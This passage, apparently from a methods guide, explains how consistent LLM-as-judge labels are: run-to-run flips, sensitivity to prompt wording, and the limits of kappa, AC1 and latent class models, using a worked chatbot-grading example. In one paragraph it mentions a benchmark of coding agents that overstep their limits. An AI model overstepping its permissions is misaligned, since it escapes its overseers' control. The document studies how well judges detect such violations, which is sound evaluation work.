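The share of the same tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and design. Much of this range comes from the choice of model. Averaged over designs, GPT-5.4 found hate speech in 18.6% of the tweets and GPT-4o-mini in 39.8%. The design also mattered. Showing six tweets at a time lowered the share labelled offensive by an average of 5.9 percentage points, and asking for a confidence score raised it by 2.3. Effects varied by model, and grouping the tweets increased hate-speech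 labels in three models but reduced them in four.

Reiter and colleagues also calculated the 95% margin of error needed to cover each source of variation. The table gives the margins in percentage points, with each row adding to the one above.

| Variation covered | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of tweets | ±1.5 | ±1.7 |
| Repeated runs | ±1.6 | ±1.8 |
| Task design | ±11.1 | ±11.4 |
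| Choice of model | ±12.8 | ±17.7 |

A researcher who ran one design three times would add only about a tenth of a point to the margin of error, and would miss nearly ten points of variation between designs. Labelling more tweets under the same design wouldn't reveal that variation either.

People's labels also change with the form of a task. In an earlier study, human labellers rated the same 3,000 tweets under five versions of the task. The standard deviation of their rates across versions was 3.3 points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech. For the models it was 4.6 and 5.1, which is 1.4 and 1.9 times as much. These figures leave out the designs that asked for confidence, because none of the human versions did. The abstract of Reiter and colleagues' paper includes those designs, which makes the models look worse. The ratios are still rough because the remaining designs also differed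 from the human versions.

How people react to a labelling design doesn't predict how a model will react. Labelling both properties together lowered people's rate of offensive-language labels by 6.0 points and raised the models' rate by 2.7 points.

### A steady pass rate and unsteady labels

Random flips mostly cancel out in a pass rate. Suppose the judge is equally likely to pass or fail each of 200 of the company's 1,000 answers, and always gives each of the other 800 the same label from run to run. Two runs would then disagree on about 100 answers, but their pass counts would typically differ by only about 10, or one percentage point.

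Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, found this pattern in Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares two models' answers to 500 difficult coding and mathematics prompts. GPT-4.1 was the judge, at temperature 0. Three runs of the default setup gave one of the models overall scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but an average of 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome (win, loss or tie) from one run to another. Between the first and second runs, 56 outcomes moved in the model's favour and 49 against it.

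That is over three times the 6.4% from *Pinned and Still Unstable*, which used prompts from an earlier version of the same benchmark. The two studies used different models as judges, and Yorke's method is also more sensitive. It collects verdicts on a five-point scale with the answers in both orders and averages them, so a slight change in one verdict can turn a tie into a win. Flips were much more common in close comparisons. Where another run had produced an exact tie, 43% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% where it had shown a clear winner.

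Yorke then changed the instructions and ran each new setup twice. The excess in the last column is the share of changed outcomes minus the average rerun disagreement of the two setups.

| Setup | Change in score | Outcomes changed from default (%) | Outcomes changed on rerun (%) | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a description of the task as coding help | +0.5 | 23.3 | 17.7 | 3.8 |
| Puts accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9 | 19.3 | 6.7 |
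| Asks only for the verdict | −4.1 | 41.6 | 5.6 | 28.2 |

More than a quarter of the outcomes changed when the prompt put accuracy first, but three-quarters of that change is disagreement between reruns. The verdict-only setup was the most repeatable of the three and differed most from the default. It had no written reasoning that could vary from run to run, and it produced far more ties. It also dropped some other instructions, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

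These flips hardly affect a comparison of two models with clearly different scores. But on a leaderboard where several models are within two points of each other, the three default runs would have put the same model in 11th, 7th and 11th place out of 28. The labels are even less suitable for picking out individual items than for ranking close models.

In *COMPORCA*, Glass and Miron (2026) searched OpenOrca, a collection of 4.2 million training examples for language models, for individual responses that don't deliver what the user requested. The model LongCat-2.0 labelled the whole collection five times, once at temperature 0 and four times at 0.7. Each pass flagged between 2.7% and 3.2% of the examples, but only 1.28% were flagged in all five, so 52% to 60% of the flags from any one pass were missing from at least one other.

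Requiring five flags out of five is demanding. Any two passes gave the same label to 97.9% to 98.6% of the examples, but nearly all the examples were unflagged. Those rates therefore imply that a second pass would fail to repeat roughly a quarter to a third of the first pass's flags, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of labels, is only 0.68.

The votes show which examples are doubtful, but the majority vote doesn't reliably label them correctly. Glass and Miron checked 450 examples by hand. Of those that only one pass had flagged, 55% were failures to deliver, so the other four passes were wrong more often than not. When all five passes flagged an example, they were right 87% of the time.

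### Instructions that mean the same

Rewording a prompt can change far more verdicts than random variation does, even when both versions ask for the same thing. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), GPT-4o-mini changed about 2% of its verdicts between identical calls and 24.4% when the prompt changed. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the figures were about 4% and 13.3%.

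*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) is the broadest test. It gave 25 judges 880 items, each under two instructions with the same intended meaning, and repeated the calls to measure randomness. One pair was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only" and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." The table shows how much lower agreement was between wordings than between repeats, averaged over judges.

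| Task | Possible labels | Loss of agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Is a statement correct? | yes, no | 5.7 |
| How coherent is a summary? | 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| The same ratings, grouped into high and low | high, low | 7.4 |
| Which response is better? | A, B | 4.5 |
| Which passage is more relevant? | A, B | 3.4 |

Most of the large effect for coherence comes from its five-point scale, which gives a judge more labels to switch between. With two labels per task, rewording changed about 3 to 7 more labels in 100 than randomness alone did. Models from the same company tend to behave alike. After allowing for this, only the effects for correctness and coherence were clearly larger than the two points that Bellibatlu and colleagues consider meaningful. The test included no OpenAI models.

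These averages leave out judges that agreed with themselves on less than 90% of a task's items, because that inconsistency can make the effect of rewording look small. When rating coherence, Llama 3 8B repeated its rating every time under the same wording and kept it on 66.8% of the items under the other wording, a loss of 33.2 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash repeated its rating only 67.0% of the time and kept it on 61.6%, a loss of 5.4 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn against reading DeepSeek's smaller loss as stability. With one run of each wording, slightly more ratings would change for DeepSeek than for Llama. Averaging many runs would remove most of DeepSeek's inconsistency but wouldn't reduce Llama's.

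A supposed paraphrase can also change more than the wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark, partly because one instruction reversed the meaning of the answers, which created disagreement for every judge. For the new version they checked the structure of the instructions automatically, but nobody independently confirmed that the instructions in each of the forty pairs call for the same judgment. Yagubyan reports that a supposedly equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, but that prompt also added step-by-step instructions. With 20 runs per prompt, the majority on a close question could also change by chance.

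In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) found much larger effects with 20 prompts that asked a model to sort questions into six types. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8%. The best prompt began "Examine the meaning of the question", and the worst began "If someone asks the following question". The labels varied less when the task was to rate the truth of political claims. Taking a majority vote across ten prompts reduced the variation by about 90% and raised accuracy, at ten times the cost.

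In practice, another team would write its own prompt rather than paraphrase a colleague's. In *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) had 15 people and 15 language models write prompts for judging whether a text is relevant to a search query. Removing unusable prompts left 24 for each of three versions of the task, or 72 in total. Three judge models ran them at temperature 0.

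For yes/no judgments by GPT-4o, the average kappa with expert labels was 0.43 for prompts written by models and 0.27 for prompts written by people. The reported variances imply standard deviations of about 0.05 and 0.31, respectively. All the writers followed the same guidelines, so two researchers with the same task could get judges of very different quality. People used more varied language, which may explain part of the wider spread in their results. They may also have used different thresholds for "relevant", so this tests independently written prompts rather than rewording alone.

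The paper's variances for GPT-4o don't support its conclusion that yes/no and paired judgments are less sensitive to prompts than ratings on a four-point scale. With prompts written by people, the variance was 0.098 for yes/no judgments and 0.001 for ratings.

### Is prompt sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from crude scoring. Many tests check the model's reply for an exact string, or ignore the reply and use the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. A correct answer in an unexpected form then counts as wrong, and rewording the prompt can change the form without changing the answer.

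One study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model compared the replies with the correct answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also varied much less across templates.

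This is good evidence that bad scoring can exaggerate sensitivity, but weaker evidence that the answers were stable. People checked the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, and only 73% of the questions were answered correctly under all 12 templates or incorrectly under all 12. On the hardest science benchmark, the figure was 52%. So accuracy can stay nearly constant while the prompt changes which questions a model gets right, though some of these changes could be random, since the prompts weren't rerun.

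Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that the experiment varied a different prompt. Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions to the models being tested and kept the judge's prompt fixed. Replacing string matching with a judge makes the judge's sensitivity to wording more important, but the experiment doesn't measure it. The judge also had the correct answers, which probably made it more consistent.

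The objection still applies to judges in two ways. First, software may fail to read a verdict, as often happened with Gemini in Weng and colleagues' safety study. *JudgeSense* limits this problem by asking for one of a few fixed labels and counting unreadable replies separately. Second, too few repeats can make a judge look more sensitive to wording than it is. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, with 40 items, 24 prompts and two runs, correcting for this reduced Qwen's apparent sensitivity from 0.072 to 0.007, so about nine-tenths of the apparent effect was an artefact of that judge's randomness.

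## Cohen's kappa when two prompts pass different shares

The strict and relaxed prompts agree on 780 of the 1,000 chatbot answers, with a kappa of 0.56. The relaxed prompt passes 700 answers and the strict one passes 500, so at least 200 answers must get different labels even if both prompts produce the same ranking. Kappa alone can therefore overstate how differently the two prompts lead a model to judge the answers.

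### The highest kappa that two pass rates allow

Agreement would be highest if all 500 answers that pass under the strict prompt also passed under the relaxed one. Both prompts would then fail the same 300 answers, and raw agreement would be 0.80. Chance agreement depends only on the pass rates, so it stays at 0.50, and the highest possible kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. The observed 0.56 is 93% of that maximum. Cohen described this limit in his 1960 paper. Kappa can reach 1 only if both labellers pass the same share of answers.

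If H is the higher pass rate and L the lower one, the ceiling is

κ_max = 2L(1 − H) / [(H − L) + 2L(1 − H)]

The highest kappa that two prompts can reach depends on their pass rates as well as on the gap between them. A four-point gap limits kappa to 0.92 if the pass rates are 52% and 48%, but to 0.48 if they are 98% and 94%.

A large gap between pass rates can push kappa almost to zero. In Weng and colleagues' safety experiment, DeepSeek changed 70.5% of its labels between the strict and lenient policies, always from unsafe to safe. By this formula, kappa between the two sets of labels is at most 0.06, whatever the exact pass rates were. Every record labeled safe under the strict policy was also labeled safe under the lenient one, even though a kappa that low usually suggests the labels are unrelated.

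Dividing kappa by its ceiling gives 0.93 for the chatbot answers, which shows that the disagreement is mostly about how many answers to pass. But this ratio shouldn't replace the 0.56, because the company still has 200 more passes under one prompt than under the other.

### Splitting the disagreement and testing its direction

Let b be the number of answers that only the relaxed prompt passes and c the number that only the strict prompt passes. Then

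b + c = |b − c| + 2 × min(b, c)

or 220 = 200 + 20. The 200 answers, or 20 percentage points, are the difference in pass rates. The other 20 answers, or 2 points, are an exchange. Each prompt passes 10 answers that the other fails, which leaves the pass rates unchanged.

Raising the threshold on the same ranking of answers would change labels only from pass to fail, so the changes from fail to pass must have another cause, such as random variation or a change in the ranking.

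The difference of 200 passes is far larger than the 15 or so that random flips would typically produce. McNemar's test makes that comparison formal. It ignores the 780 answers whose labels stayed the same, and its statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 200² / 220 ≈ 182

and chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in pass rates is about 17 to 23 points.

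If 110 answers had flipped in each direction, both prompts would pass 60% of the answers, the statistic would be 0, and kappa would be 0.54. Kappa is therefore nearly the same whether the pass rates differ by 20 points or are equal.

In *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, Landis and Koch (1977) analysed the diagnoses of two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, who independently reviewed the same patients' records for multiple sclerosis. Of the 149 Winnipeg patients, the Winnipeg neurologist classed 84 as certain cases and the New Orleans neurologist classed 44. Only the Winnipeg neurologist was certain about 46 patients, and only the New Orleans neurologist was certain about 6. Landis and Koch tested whether the two doctors used the categories equally often, as McNemar's test does for two labels, and then separately measured their agreement on individual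 patients with kappa. According to Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, several authors recommend testing whether the labellers' rates differ because kappa is so sensitive to those rates.

### When nearly every answer passes

Now suppose a later version of the chatbot is much better. The strict prompt passes 940 of 1,000 answers, and the relaxed prompt passes the same 940 plus 40 more.

| | Strict prompt: pass | Strict prompt: fail | Total |
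|---|---|---|---|
| **Relaxed prompt: pass** | 940 | 40 | 980 |
| **Relaxed prompt: fail** | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| **Total** | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is 0.96. Chance agreement is 0.98 × 0.94 + 0.02 × 0.06 = 0.9224, so

κ = (0.96 − 0.9224) / (1 − 0.9224) ≈ 0.48.

The prompts now disagree on 40 answers instead of 220, yet kappa has fallen from 0.56 to 0.48.

Feinstein and Cicchetti described this paradox in 1990, along with a second one. As *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1* recounts, high raw agreement can come with a low kappa when one label dominates, and kappa can be higher when the two labellers' totals are lopsided in different ways. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin put both effects into numbers in 1993, in work that the web page *Kappa Variations* sets out. Their prevalence index, PI, is the share of items that both labellers pass minus the share that both fail. Their bias index,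 BI, is the difference between the two pass rates. With p as the raw agreement,

κ = (2p − 1 − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

In the first example, PI and BI are both 0.20, so their effects cancel and κ = 2p − 1 = 0.56. In the second, PI is 0.92 and BI is only 0.04, so κ is 0.48 even though 2p − 1 is 0.92.

For a given raw agreement, a larger difference in pass rates raises kappa because it slightly reduces the agreement expected by chance. That is why the evenly split flips above gave a kappa of 0.54 instead of 0.56. The ceiling still applies because a difference in pass rates also forces some disagreement, which lowers kappa.

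Kappa can also fall when the judges haven't changed at all. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, derives how it depends on the share of good items. Suppose two judges each label 90% of good answers and 90% of bad answers correctly, and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the answers, however many are good, but kappa varies widely:

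| Share of answers that are good | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| 95% | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.82 | 0.07 |

A company that tracked the kappa between two such judges would see it fall as its chatbot improved.

### Is a low kappa at high agreement a false alarm?

Papers that report a low kappa with high raw agreement often attribute it to the rarity of one label. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) does so for a test of how AI agents use tools such as a stock-price lookup. A rule-based program and two model judges labelled each agent's record. For "unnecessary tool use", raw agreement was 95% and Fleiss' kappa across all three was 0.23. For skipping a needed tool, raw agreement was only 89%, but kappa was 0.78.

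The 95% agreement is unimpressive because the "unnecessary" label is rare, but the disagreement still matters. If the 95% is the average over pairs of labellers, the two figures imply that a labeller gave the label to about 3% of the records, and that when one labeller gave it, another did so only about a quarter of the time. The same problem is milder in the second chatbot example, where only 20 of the 60 answers that fail under the strict prompt also fail under the relaxed one. A company that uses the labels to find bad answers would get very different lists from the two prompts.

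*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, reports kappas near or below zero between model judges and people on rare violations. It attributes these low kappas mainly to the rarity of the violations, but also reports that most disagreements came from runs with exceptionally long logs. If the judges lose track of what happened in long logs, as the paper suggests they may, the low kappas partly reflect a real weakness in the judges.

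Kappa adds information when one judge barely distinguishes between answers, as a study of medical chatbots shows. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small models label whether an answer recommended lab tests or a specialist.

| Pair of judges | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and OLMo | 97.58% | 0.000 |
| Llama and Qwen | 96.22% | 0.000 |
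| OLMo and Qwen | 96.24% | 0.375 |

These figures fit together if Llama never labeled an answer "yes". OLMo would then have labeled 2.4% of the answers "yes", Qwen 3.8%, and both 1.2%, which gives exactly the reported kappa of 0.375. Llama's 97.58% agreement with OLMo would mean only that OLMo rarely used the "yes" label.

On another question, whether the answer advised the patient to seek medical care, Llama gave nearly every answer a yes. It agreed with OLMo on only 16.42% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.008. Kappa is close to zero in both cases because knowing Llama's label for an answer barely helps predict OLMo's.

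### When both judges pass everything

If both prompts passed all 1,000 answers, raw agreement and chance agreement would both be 1, so kappa would be 0/0, which is undefined. This happened in *Clinical and healthcare systems-level interventions for postpartum hemorrhage prevention and management*, a review of medical studies in Nigeria, when two pairs of reviewers excluded every article in their batches. The review treats the missing values as consensus. The reviewers did agree, but we can't tell from these batches whether they would have chosen the same articles to include.

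With a single fail, kappa is defined again but no more informative. If one prompt passes all 1,000 answers and the other passes 999, agreement is 99.9% and kappa is 0. The company needs a set with more bad answers to learn whether the two prompts agree about them.

### PABAK and AC1

Some researchers replace kappa with a measure that stays high when one label dominates. Byrt and colleagues' own adjustment, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa or PABAK, sets chance agreement at one half:

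PABAK = (p − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2p − 1

PABAK is just raw agreement on another scale. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6% of their labels of AI agents' reasoning, and the mean PABAK was 0.853. Doubling 0.926 and subtracting 1 gives 0.852, so the PABAK adds no information to the percentage.

Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement from the average of the two pass rates, q:

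AC1 = (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), with pₑ = 2q(1 − q)

Gwet assumes that labellers guess on only some items and label the rest correctly. A guess is equally likely to be a pass or a fail, so it produces agreement half the time. Gwet approximates the share of items that involve guessing by 4q(1 − q), which is 1 when passes and fails are equally common and approaches 0 as nearly all labels become the same. The expected agreement from guessing is half that share, or 2q(1 − q).

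| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rates, relaxed and strict | 70% and 50% | 98% and 94% |
| Raw agreement | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Kappa | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Highest possible kappa | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| PABAK | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| AC1 | 0.58 | 0.96 |

Gwet's assumptions don't suit a comparison of strict and relaxed prompts very well. A judge that fails good answers because its prompt is strict is neither guessing nor right. The share of passes is also a poor guide to how often judges guess. If half the answers are good and two judges label every answer correctly, 4q(1 − q) equals 1, which implies that every label involved a guess.

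A judge that doesn't read the answers can also get a high AC1. In the second example, a judge that passed everything would have a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.98 with the relaxed prompt, higher than the strict prompt's 0.96. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* likewise found that AC1 stays very close to raw agreement when the labellers agree on only one of the two labels.

Gwet's main example has this pattern. Two raters classify 125 people as having a trait or not. They agree that 118 have it and disagree on the other seven. Agreement is 94.4%, kappa is −0.02 and AC1 is 0.94. Gwet expects such raters to be highly reliable, and that seems fair for positive cases. But the raters never agree on a negative, so someone who needs to find the negatives has no reason to trust either rater.

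Zhao and colleagues used PABAK and AC1 instead of kappa for the human checks in their citation study because the labels were heavily skewed. In one check, two annotators agreed on 184 of 200 pairs of answers, for an AC1 of 0.918, and judged 183 of those pairs equivalent. At least one annotator saw a difference in the remaining 17 of the 200 pairs, and the two agreed on only one of them. The check supports the claim that most pairs were equivalent, but it doesn't show that the annotators could reliably identify the exceptions.

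### Verbal grades

Most papers describe kappa values using Landis and Koch's labels: "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing the neurologists' diagnoses in their example.

The divisions between grades of kappa don't account for the ceiling that different pass rates impose. Two prompts with pass rates of 70% and 50% can't get above "moderate", however consistently they rank the answers. A high kappa can also hide a difference in strictness. Soni's two model judges had an average kappa of 0.77 with each other, which is "substantial", but one of them gave agents credit for clean tool use about six percentage points less often than the other.

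Researchers also disagree about how to describe agreement scores. Liu, Qiu and colleagues take 0.60 as the minimum for strong agreement and note that many texts require 0.80. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* calls its PABAK of 0.853 "substantial", although it would be "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. Landis and Koch made that scale for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying it to AC1. On that scale, the second chatbot example would be "moderate" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

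### Disagreement that comes from the labels on offer

With more than two labels, a single kappa can also hide which labels get swapped when the prompt changes. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, had two sizes of GPT-5.4 read hospital discharge summaries and fill in 17 items, such as whether the patient had acute kidney injury, with "yes", "no" or "not documented". Three prompts asked for the same information. One was written in continuous prose, one asked for quotations first, and one was a questionnaire. The study had no expert labels.

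On 1,500 summaries, the median kappa between prompts was 0.69 for the small model and 0.68 for the large one. Merging "no" with "not documented" raised these to 0.81 and 0.91. In a larger set of 6,500 summaries, labelled by the small model, the merger removed 68.6% of all disagreements. Only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no". The prompts mostly agreed on whether a summary reported a problem. When it didn't, they differed on whether the label was "no" or "not documented".

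Whether that disagreement matters depends on the use. A hospital that counts patients with kidney injury can merge the two labels, but one that checks whether doctors recorded a negative finding needs to keep them separate. For a few items, merging the labels lowered kappa, even though it can't add disagreements. Murin's explanation is that some pairs of prompts used all three labels consistently, and the merger discarded that agreement.

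The two models' medians are nearly equal, but moving to the larger model lowered kappa between prompts by 0.40 for acute kidney injury and raised it by 0.42 for cognitive impairment. The prompts may agree more than independently written ones would, because Murin used an automatic procedure to rewrite the questionnaire where it consistently differed from the other two prompts.

### Correlations and strictness

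Researchers often compare marks on a scale by correlation, which has the same problem because it doesn't measure strictness. If a judge took 200 points off every essay, its correlation with the human marks wouldn't change.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found differences of about that size. Twelve models, all given the same marking instructions, scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Each model's correlation with the human marks was between 0.47 and 0.56. But the models' average marks spanned 219 points, from 189 below the human average (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 30 above it (Llama 3.3 70B). The human marks are a weak standard for accuracy because they came from online practice platforms that give no information about the markers, but the 219-point range doesn't depend on them.

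Quadratically weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, falls when a judge becomes harsher. It also falls when the marks become less accurate in other ways, so it can't measure strictness by itself. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 was 147 points below the human average and had a weighted kappa of 0.35, while Nova 2 Lite was 23 points below and had a slightly lower kappa of 0.33.

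Such differences matter a great deal once there is a pass mark. Amazon's Nova Lite was 148 points too harsh on average. With a pass mark of 600, it failed essays that the human marks would pass in 56% of all cases. Its correlation of 0.47 does not show this.

These gaps are between models, but wording can affect them too. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the marking instructions, the ranking of models from harshest to most lenient stayed much the same in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed more for a set of English essays (0.56).

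### What to report beside kappa

The most useful addition is the full table of counts, from which a reader can calculate every measure in this section. With more than two labels, the table needs a count for every combination of labels, as in the neurologists' table. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside chance-corrected measures because some of its questions get "no" almost every time. Raw agreement doesn't show which prompt is stricter, so readers also need the pass rates and the direction of the flips.

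For the original 1,000 answers, the company could write:

The relaxed prompt passed 700 of 1,000 answers and the strict prompt passed 500. The relaxed prompt alone passed 210 answers, and the strict prompt alone passed 10. Cohen's kappa was 0.56, and the highest value these pass rates allow is 0.60.

If a paper leaves out the two-by-two table, a reader can still rebuild it from kappa and both pass rates, but not from kappa alone. For example, pass rates of 70% and 50% give a chance agreement of 0.50, so a kappa of 0.56 means a raw agreement of 0.50 + 0.56 × 0.50 = 0.78. The share of answers that both prompts pass is then (0.78 + 0.70 + 0.50 − 1) / 2 = 0.49, or 490 of 1,000 answers, and the other three counts follow by subtraction.

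## What agreement shows when there are no expert labels

The chatbot company could take its raw agreement of 78%, or its kappa of 0.56, as a sign that most of the labels are right. Its reasoning might go like this:

1. The two prompts agree on many more answers than chance would produce.
2. Agreement beyond chance has a common cause.
3. The common cause is the true quality of the answers.
4. So most of the labels are correct.

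The counts show that the prompts agree more often than they would by chance. It is reasonable to infer a common cause, but that cause may not be quality. Both prompts go to the same model with the same help pages. If a help page is out of date, or if the model passes anything fluent, the labels will agree for that reason.

A measurement is *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result, and *valid* if it measures what it should. Counting a keyword, as Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, point out, is trivially easy to repeat but usually a poor measure of the concept. Kappa is a measure of reliability. Its formula contains the two sets of labels and no term for the truth, so it is 0.56 in every row of this table:

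| Which labels are right | Good answers | Strict prompt's accuracy | Relaxed prompt's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the strict ones | 50% | 100% | 78% |
| All the relaxed ones | 70% | 78% | 100% |
| Some of each (the specialist's reading) | 60% | 86% | 84% |
| Quality is unrelated to either | 50% | 50% | 50% |

### What agreement does prove

Agreement still puts a limit on accuracy. Let a be the raw agreement, and let g be the share of answers on which the prompts agree and are both right. On the other agreed answers, a − g, both are wrong. On the remaining 1 − a they disagree, and exactly one of them is right because there are only two labels. The two accuracies therefore add up to

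A₁ + A₂ = 2g + (1 − a)

Since g lies between 0 and a,

1 − a ≤ A₁ + A₂ ≤ 1 + a

The mean accuracy of the two prompts must be between (1 − a)/2 and (1 + a)/2, which for the company is between 0.11 and 0.89. The specialist's figures add up to 1.70, so g is 0.74. The prompts were both right on 740 answers and both wrong on 40.

The range of possible mean accuracies for two prompts is exactly as wide as their agreement rate. Their mean accuracy must be 50% if they never agree, and can be anything from 0 to 100% if they always agree. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) give the extreme case of two labellers who agree perfectly on a yes/no task because both are always wrong.

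Low agreement can therefore prove error without any expert labels. If the company needs both prompts to be at least 90% accurate, their accuracies must add up to at least 1.80. The maximum is 1.78, so at least one prompt fails the requirement. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) extends this approach by working out every evaluation of the judges that is logically consistent with their responses, including those in which the judges make the same mistakes.

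The limit holds for any standard of what counts as good, as long as the labels from both prompts are scored against the same one. In Weng and colleagues' safety experiment, DeepSeek gave only 29.5% of records the same label under the strict and lenient policies, so its mean accuracy under the two policies was at most 65% by any one definition of "safe". The policies define "safe" differently, though, so DeepSeek could still have followed each one perfectly.

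### Agreement between independent labellers

Agreement between labellers is evidence that a label is correct when the labellers are independent. If two witnesses who have never met describe the same car, they probably both saw it. Coincidence is a bigger problem with pass/fail labels, because each item has only one wrong label, so two labellers who are both wrong always agree. If two labellers are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on the wrong label for 4% of items.

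With independent mistakes, agreement does say something about accuracy. If both prompts had the same accuracy p for good and bad answers alike, then

a = p² + (1 − p)²

and an agreement of 0.78 would give p = 0.87. It would equally give p = 0.13, so the company also has to assume that its prompts are right more often than not.

In the running example, the specialist's labels show that the two prompts' mistakes are not independent. The relaxed prompt fails 5% of the 600 good answers and passes 32.5% of the 400 bad ones. The strict prompt fails 20% of the good answers and passes 5% of the bad ones. If the mistakes were independent, both prompts would fail 600 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 6 good answers and pass 400 × 0.325 × 0.05 = 6.5 bad ones, for an expected total of 12.5 shared errors. There are actually 40. At the same accuracies, independent mistakes would give 72.5% agreement. The extra shared errors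 raise it to 78% without making either prompt more accurate.

### Latent class models

Latent class models treat the true label as a hidden variable and use the pattern of agreement between labellers to estimate both that label and each labeller's error rates. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced a well-known model of this kind for patient records, where several doctors may record different answers and nobody knows the true one.

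Their method starts with a guess at each item's true label, such as the majority vote. It then estimates each labeller's error rates as if the guesses were right, and uses those rates to calculate new probabilities for the true labels. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

The second step can overturn a majority. In an example adapted from Passonneau and Carpenter, 20% of answers are good. Three labellers pass 75%, 65% and 90% of the good answers, and 40%, 30% and 20% of the bad ones. The first two pass an answer and the third fails it. The relative weights of the two possibilities are

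good: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

bad: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

so the answer has only an 11% chance of being good, despite two passes out of three.

Multiplying the three rates together is correct only if the labellers' errors are independent given the true label. That is, once we know an answer is bad, learning that one labeller passed it doesn't change the probability that another did.

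Even with that assumption, two labellers on one set of items aren't enough to estimate the five unknowns, which are the share of good answers and each prompt's sensitivity and specificity. The company's table has only three independent counts, because the fourth follows from the total. With a third labeller, there would be seven independent counts and seven unknowns.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, found another way to estimate error rates without knowing the correct answers. They applied two tests to two populations with different rates of disease, assuming that each test's error rates were the same in both. This gives six independent proportions from which to estimate six unknowns, which are the disease rate in each population and the two error rates of each test. Their example used two tuberculosis tests on 555 people from a school district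 and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% and 71.7% of these groups were infected, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. The estimated miss rates were close to the 3.0% and 3.3% found among 362 patients with laboratory-proven tuberculosis.

The company could try this by separating easy customer questions from hard ones. But a model may judge answers to hard questions less accurately, and then the error rates wouldn't be the same in both groups.

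The method also has a second solution that fits the data equally well, with "diseased" and "healthy" swapped throughout and the error rates changed to match. Hui and Walter rule it out by assuming that the standard test is better than chance, which agreement data alone can't establish.

### Why two prompts to one model aren't independent

Hui and Walter consider independent errors reasonable when two tests have unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, although their own two tests were both skin tests. Two prompts to the same model have almost everything in common. If the model lacks the information that a product was discontinued, it lacks it under both prompts, and both labels can be wrong for that reason.

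A latent class model can estimate the wrong hidden variable. Suppose the language model responds to whether an answer sounds right. Of the 600 good answers, 540 sound right, and so do 100 of the 400 bad ones. Three prompts each pass 95% of the answers that sound right and 5% of the rest, and their labels are independent given how an answer sounds. With enough data, the latent class model will therefore estimate that 64% of the answers are good and that each prompt is 95% accurate. Each prompt's real accuracy is 81%. The output contains no warning of this error because the latent class model fits the labels perfectly.

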